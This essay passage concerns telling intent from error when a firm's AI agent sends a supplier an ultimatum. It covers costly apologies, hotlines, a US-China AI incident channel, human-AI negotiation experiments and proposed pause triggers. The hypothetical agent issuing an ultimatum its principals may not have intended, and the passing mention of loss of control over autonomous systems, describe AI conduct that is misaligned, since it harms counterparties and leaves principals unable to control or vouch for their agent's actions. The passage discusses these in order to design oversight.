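Apologies can also sway people without being good evidence of intent. According to *Sorries seem to have the harder words*, people whose partner betrayed them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma were more likely to resume cooperating if the partner apologised. *Moral licensing, instrumental apology and insincerity aversion* describes an experiment by Fischbacher and Utikal in which an apology reduced punishment only when the intention behind the harm was ambiguous, and backfired when the harm was plainly deliberate. The intention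 behind an agent's ultimatum is almost always ambiguous, so an apology should work well for the food company whether or not it is innocent.

Requiring a sacrifice from anyone who apologises can separate sincere apologies from fake ones, even if the sacrifice is the same for everyone. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* models players who sometimes defect by accident and can apologise to restore cooperation. A sincere player gets a long period of cooperation for one sacrifice, while a faker can cheat only once before having to make the sacrifice again.

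The payoffs used earlier for tit-for-tat show how large the cost must be. Cooperation earns each player 2 points a round more than mutual defection (3 instead of 1), and a single successful cheat earns 4 more (5 instead of 1). If each round has a probability w of being followed by another, and nobody makes further errors, an apology costing c is worthwhile for a sincere player but not for a faker when

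4 < c < 2 / (1 − w)

When w is 0.9, any apology cost between 4 and 20 points deters fakers without deterring sincere players. When w is 0.5 or below, any cost high enough to deter fakers also deters sincere players. If the cost goes to the injured player as compensation, a player fooled by a fake apology still comes out ahead, receiving more than 4 points and losing at most 3 to the cheat.

*Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* sets out the same theory, in which compensation signals honesty and a bare "I'm sorry" does not. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* reports that apologies sustain cooperation in such models if the offender bears the cost. Here the food company has to bear it. If its agent automatically gives a 2% credit to every supplier that complains, the credit is only another default and is little evidence of the company's attitude to this supplier.

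The food company could support its claim of a mistake in several ways, though a hostile company could get round each of them:

| What the company does | Why it helps | How a hostile company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the act, by withdrawing the deadline and returning any discount it won | The company keeps nothing from the alleged mistake | It repeats the demand once it has found another supplier |
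| Compensates the carton maker for its losses | Paying makes little sense for a company about to leave | It pays to gain time if it urgently needs boxes |
| Opens its signed log for that afternoon | The owner can check that nobody typed a deadline | Someone gave the instruction outside the log |
| Replaces the agent or rewrites its instructions | The company gives up a tool that was winning discounts | The new agent turns out to be just as harsh |

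The manager should apologize personally, because even an awkward two-minute call could do more good than a page from the agent. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) argues that a convincing apology shows that the offender understands the harm and cares enough to have worked at it. A language model can describe the carton maker's grievance accurately in seconds, so a well-written message no longer proves that anyone at the food company has thought about it. An experiment by Forster, Billingsley and colleagues (2021), *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value*, supports part of this argument. It found that apologies lead to forgiveness partly by showing that the offender values the relationship.

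*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective ways for a robot to regain trust, and that people trust a robot more if it tries to fix its mistake, even if the fix is imperfect. But an owner who regains confidence in the food company's agent still doesn't know what the manager wants.

### Direct lines between governments

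During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, and it opened that August. It was a teleprinter line, so leaders exchanged written messages and had time to translate and consider them.

In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson ordered aircraft from a carrier towards the scene, which Soviet leaders could have mistaken for the start of an American intervention. Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that the aircraft were only going to investigate. He couldn't prove this over the hotline, but Soviet leaders learned quickly, and directly from him, what to expect. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so they could compare his explanation with what the aircraft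 did.

The hotline was for heads of government, but most of the dangerous encounters involved people of much lower rank. In 1972, after years of collisions and close passes, the American and Soviet navies made an agreement on incidents at sea. It barred mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and provided signals for captains to announce manoeuvres. The navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés, and their officers met every year to review them. The agreement prevented much of the ambiguity, so fewer encounters needed an explanation.

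In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said a related dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a secure line, modelled on the Moscow hotline, for cases such as a major malfunction or loss of control over an autonomous system, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

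EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out that, by mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials have described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents. That works if the country whose system misbehaves notices first. If the other country notices first, it needs to be able to get answers from someone with access to the system's instructions, and the published terms don't provide for this.

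After a summit in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both countries keep to this, a major attack will be good evidence that somebody intended it, and blaming an AI will be a poor excuse. It will still be unclear whether smaller acts, such as a network intrusion, were intended.

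A channel also works only if the principals have time to use it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the great powers kept proxy wars from drawing them into direct conflict during the Cold War partly because they could talk to each other and had hours to decide. They expect AI to shorten those decision times. A hotline is of little use if getting an answer takes an hour and automated systems retaliate within a minute.

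### A named contact and a pause in commerce

The commercial counterpart could be a clause in a supply contract. Each firm would name a person, and no message from an agent could end the account or impose a penalty until the two people had spoken or a fixed time had passed. Many supply contracts already require notice and a chance to fix the problem before one side can terminate for a breach. But an unexplained ultimatum usually isn't a breach, so those clauses wouldn't stop a quarrel that began with an ultimatum.

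The firms should exchange phone numbers when they sign the contract, because a number in an agent's message might lead to another agent or a fraudster. The contact must be able to see and change the agent's instructions, and needs a deputy to cover holidays. The pause must also suspend any deadline the agent has set. Otherwise the carton maker's owner, who has two hours to answer, would still lose the order while waiting for the manager to call back.

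The two firms could also borrow from the navies. They could agree that only a message with a particular label counts as a final offer, and that an agent needs a person's approval to use the label. Once a quarter, the owner and the manager could go over the messages that had surprised either of them, even if no dispute had followed.

### What a person adds to a negotiation

Involving people again has drawbacks. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of combining a person with a model. In groups of three, 243 people played the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used. Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't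 veto it. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help, and nobody could see whether the others had used it.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share of the possible gain, compared with people without AI (percentage points) | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Average joint gain from accepted offers made with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
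| Average joint gain from accepted offers made without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

In an earlier experiment, people without AI had captured 53.7% of the possible gain. The paper's abstract calls the improvement with delegates significant, but the p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Players clearly preferred the adviser, often because it left them in control, while 21% wanted no AI.

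Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the proposals they requested from the adviser, more often to shrink a trade than to enlarge it. Only 30.5% of players changed their offers after hearing from the coach. But accepted offers made with the adviser were worth nearly as much as the delegate's, so worse AI-assisted offers account for only about a sixth of the gap in value per trade between the adviser and delegate games. Most of the gap came from offers that players made without AI, which were better in the delegate games. The reason is unclear, but players who declined to use a delegate may have been better traders. Waiting for the model also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving less time to consider the adviser's suggestions.

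The experiment doesn't show whether involving a person in the negotiation improves understanding, because it didn't measure what players believed about each other's intentions. The players were strangers in a single session, so they had no relationship to damage. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the cautious, even swaps people favour may build trust over longer negotiations, which would justify the filter despite its drawbacks, but a nine-turn game is too short to test this.

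A manager who approves every message adds delay and tells the owner little. The owner learns more when the manager answers a question directly.

### When to stop and ask

Nobody can phone about every reorder. Whether a call is worthwhile depends on how much the owner stands to lose by guessing. As before, E is the cost of excusing a hostile customer and A is the cost of punishing a cooperative one. If asking would remove a share r of the expected loss, it is worth

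V = r × min [P(H) × E, P(C) × A]

The formula takes the smaller of the two losses because an owner who couldn't ask would choose the less costly mistake. If the chance of hostility is 28%, E is $30,000, A is $20,000 and a call would halve the expected loss, the call is worth $4,200. On a small reorder where E is $100 and A is $200, it is worth $14, which may be less than the value of the owner's time. Asking is worth more before an irreversible act, because nobody can correct the mistake later.

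The following triggers are a proposal based on this reasoning. Nobody appears to have tested them, and the waiting times are guesses.

| What an agent is about to do | What happens first |
|---|---|
| Make a blunt offer or refuse one on a routine order | Nothing, but people read a sample of messages every month |
| Shorten credit, demand a deposit or move a large share of orders | Both contacts get a notice, and either can object within one working day |
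| End the account, impose a penalty or call in a debt | The contacts speak, or two working days pass |
| Respond to fraud, stolen credentials or physical danger | The agent limits the harm at once, and the contacts speak afterwards |

*Choose Your Agent* proposes something similar for one side of a deal, a "veto window" in which the agent's action waits in a queue and goes ahead unless its user objects. It warns that users who feel they must check everything will lose the benefit of delegating. Pausing only when a trigger is met could keep the workload manageable. If a buyer's agent deals with a thousand suppliers a month and 2% of them need a 15-minute call, the calls take five hours. If 300 suppliers trigger a pause on the same day, the buyer should suspend the agent instead of making 300 calls.

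People misread each other on the phone too. The owner may take the manager's surprise for acting, and the manager may not know that finance has already chosen another supplier. These are reasons to set r well below 1 in the formula, but the call can still help. The manager's answer, unlike the ultimatum, comes from someone who holds at least part of the intention. The owner can also ask follow-up questions, or ask to speak to finance if finance may be making the decision.

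A hostile company could also exploit the pause by claiming a mistake, accepting two more days of deliveries and using the time to sign with a rival. The contract can limit this by fixing the length of the pause, allowing only one per dispute and keeping existing orders on their old terms for both sides. The carton maker could still refuse new orders on credit while it waits. The owner should also keep a record of the explanations. If the manager says the agent is fixed and another "accidental" ultimatum arrives a month later, the owner should trust the second explanation much less.
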